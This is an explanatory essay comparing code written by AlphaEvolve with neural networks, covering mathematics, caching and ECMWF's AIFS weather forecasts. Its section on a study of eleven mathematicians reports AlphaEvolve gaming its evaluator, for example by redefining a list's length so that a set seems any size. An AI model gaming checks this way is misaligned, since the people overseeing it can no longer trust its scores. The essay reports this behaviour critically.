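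In several of the other successes, AlphaEvolve writes code that builds, trains or runs a neural network, and the network still produces the answers. AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and cut one type of error by 30%. It helped another network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Pushmeet Kohli of Google describes this work as a demonstration in simulations. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

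Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) published statements from 16 organisations in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* when Google released AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July. FM Logistic reported that its warehouse routes had become 10.4% more efficient. The software company JetBrains said its engineers still review the code and decide what to release. A vice president of the quantum computing company qBraid praised AlphaEvolve for returning something they "could read, verify, and understand".

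All 16 statements are favourable, and the figures come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve, and its customers. They are good evidence that generated code can be useful in demanding commercial systems, since companies have little reason to keep running code that makes things worse. But they can't be used to estimate how often the method works, because Google doesn't report how many customers tried AlphaEvolve without success. Most of the figures also compare the new code with the customer's old code, so they don't show whether a neural network given the same effort would have done better.

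In a University of Texas study, *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write rules for choosing what to remove from a cache. (One of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, also worked on AlphaEvolve.) Each search generated 500 rules and tested them on a single recording of real data requests. In all eight searches, the best rule matched or beat 14 existing methods on the recording used in that search.

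The results on other recordings were less even. One rule beat all the existing methods on 48% of the recordings in its collection, while another did so on only 14%. GDSF, which people designed, was the best method on average in both collections. These results don't fit the paper's title very well, but they fit its more modest argument that a company can generate a separate rule for each situation. Dwivedula and colleagues list several disadvantages of neural networks for such tasks, including slow decisions and opaque behaviour, but none of the 14 methods is a neural network.

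### Eleven mathematicians and their experiments

In mathematics, AlphaEvolve's results are often harder to read than FunSearch's. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969.

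For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve writes a program that searches for an answer rather than a program that describes it. Each search program starts from the best answer so far and tries to improve it within a limit such as 1,000 seconds. The final answer may come from a series of different search programs. Reading the last of them wouldn't necessarily explain the answer, whereas reading FunSearch's program did.

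*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve over three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose, and some published papers about their discoveries. An experiment could produce tens of thousands of programs, many over a thousand lines long.

The mathematicians mostly judged progress by looking first at the chart of scores, then at the objects those programs had produced, such as sets of points, and at pictures of those objects, rather than by reading the programs. Short AI-written summaries helped them decide which programs were worth a closer look. Some let an experiment run longer, hoping for a simpler program, or studied a promising group of programs to find an idea they could use elsewhere. So they sometimes used the code as the FunSearch researchers had, but only after other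 evidence had pointed them to it.

The participants' biggest difficulty was getting AlphaEvolve to work on the problem they had in mind. It often found ways to raise the score without making progress. In one case, it created its own type of list and redefined its length, which can make a set appear to be any size to an evaluator that measures it by length. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". An AI reviewer caught many known tricks before an experiment started, but new ones still appeared during the experiment.

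A correct score could also be uninformative. One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few flat planes as possible. The score counted whole planes, so most changes to a program didn't affect it, and AlphaEvolve had no measure of which changes were helping. The research team suggested letting programs miss some edges for a large penalty. The participant pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges could be a very different problem from cutting all of them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already listed a finely graded score among the conditions under which FunSearch works best.

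Participants also lost track of dozens of slightly different experiments. When they asked the AI assistant to update one function, it sometimes ruined the rest of the evaluator.

Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, studied an interface they had built themselves, and had no comparison group. Their participants had no strict limits on computing time, unlike most mathematicians. Still, the developers had little reason to exaggerate how rarely people read the programs. FunSearch's functions were usually no more than 20 lines long, and reading one led to a discovery. Once programs reach a thousand lines, even experts with a strong interest in the result look for something easier to examine.

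### Weather forecasts from a neural network

In weather forecasting, a neural network in daily use does better than a program. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both. The older system, the IFS, is a large program that uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The newer system, the AIFS, is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. Its single forecast became operational in February 2025. In July, ECMWF added an *ensemble*, a group of forecasts that shows how likely different outcomes are.

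Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the network's errors in forecasts several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics program's. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which is equivalent to an extra half day to a day of warning. It also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much more accurately, but it makes the storms too weak, and its intensity errors are generally larger than the physics program's.

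ECMWF develops and tests both systems, so the comparison has the neural control that most reports on AlphaEvolve lack. However, people wrote the physics program, so the result shows that a network can beat a very good program, but not that it would beat one improved by a system like AlphaEvolve.

A weather forecast also needs far more input than Borg's scheduling rule, which takes four numbers. The forecast starts with measurements and estimates for the whole atmosphere. Searches for formulas and code did badly even on training rules with 20 inputs, so a short weather program would probably be very hard to find.

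The network still needs the physics program. As *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains, such networks mostly learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces with a physics model. They also need the physics system's estimate of the current weather to start a forecast. Building physical constraints into the AIFS substantially improved its rain forecasts.

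### Heat that the network has never seen

Record-breaking weather is a natural test of whether a network can generalise. The laws of physics don't change when a temperature record is broken, but the network has no training examples from beyond the old record.

In 2026, Zhang and other weather researchers published a worldwide test of three networks that each give a single forecast. All three predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the records would be. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that this doesn't prove that networks can't predict unfamiliar weather. Such networks learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high could equally well be 37, 39 or 41°C and the record is 40°C, the network will forecast 39°C, which is below the record. This forecast will always be too low on days when the record is broken,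 even though it is right on average.

An ensemble avoids the problem because some of its forecasts can break the record even when their average doesn't. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares four ensembles on the heat records of 2022: ECMWF's physics ensemble, the same ensemble after a standard statistical correction, and two neural ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast.

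| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records that occurred for every 100 predicted, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | 148 |
| Physics with statistical correction | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 |
| GenCast version | 11–21% | about 95 |

Three and a half days before London's record heat of 19 July 2022, every forecast in the physics ensemble was too low. The statistical correction fixed most such misses but predicted too many records. On scores that penalise both misses and false alarms, the two neural ensembles did better than the physics ensemble, with or without the correction.

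Wessel and colleagues defined a record as anything above the highest value from 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison period to 2021, so that every record they tested was more extreme than anything the networks had seen at that place in that month. They tested four neural ensembles and looked separately at records broken by larger and larger margins. For heat and cold, the networks beat the physics ensemble almost everywhere. Their lead grew with the margin for heat but shrank for wind.

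The growing lead for heat arose partly because the physics ensemble predicted too many of the most extreme records. Wessel and colleagues, however, found that it predicted too few records overall. The two teams used different reconstructions of the actual weather as their main reference, which may explain some of the disagreement. For single forecasts, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing the reference could reverse the ranking of the models.

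These results still weaken the argument that only explicit rules work outside the range of the training data, but the records were local. A network trained on data with no 40°C temperatures in London had many examples from Spain, and may have applied what it learned from them. Neither team tested the AIFS itself.

### Rain where there was no storm

The AIFS has also failed in a way that is hard to foresee in a network. Some time after it became operational, it began to predict patches of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) calls the fault "rain pox" and traces it to an update of the physics system, which had changed the soil moisture values that the network receives. Wet soil goes with rain mainly because rain makes the soil wet, but the network had learned to predict rain from wet soil.

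No line of code contained this mistake, so the engineers couldn't delete it. They corrected the soil moisture values and retrained the network with less emphasis on predicting soil moisture, so that it would mainly learn the effect of rain on soil. The retraining also slightly improved the network's scores.

The next major update to the physics system went live on 12 May 2026, and this time ECMWF introduced a new version of the AIFS on the same day, trained on early data from the updated system. Even so, ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some forecasts got worse, especially in the Arctic, although the neural ensemble still generally predicted temperatures there better than the physics program. ECMWF thinks one remaining weakness is due to a shortage of training data on winter sea ice, and expects that weakness to diminish as the updated system produces more data.
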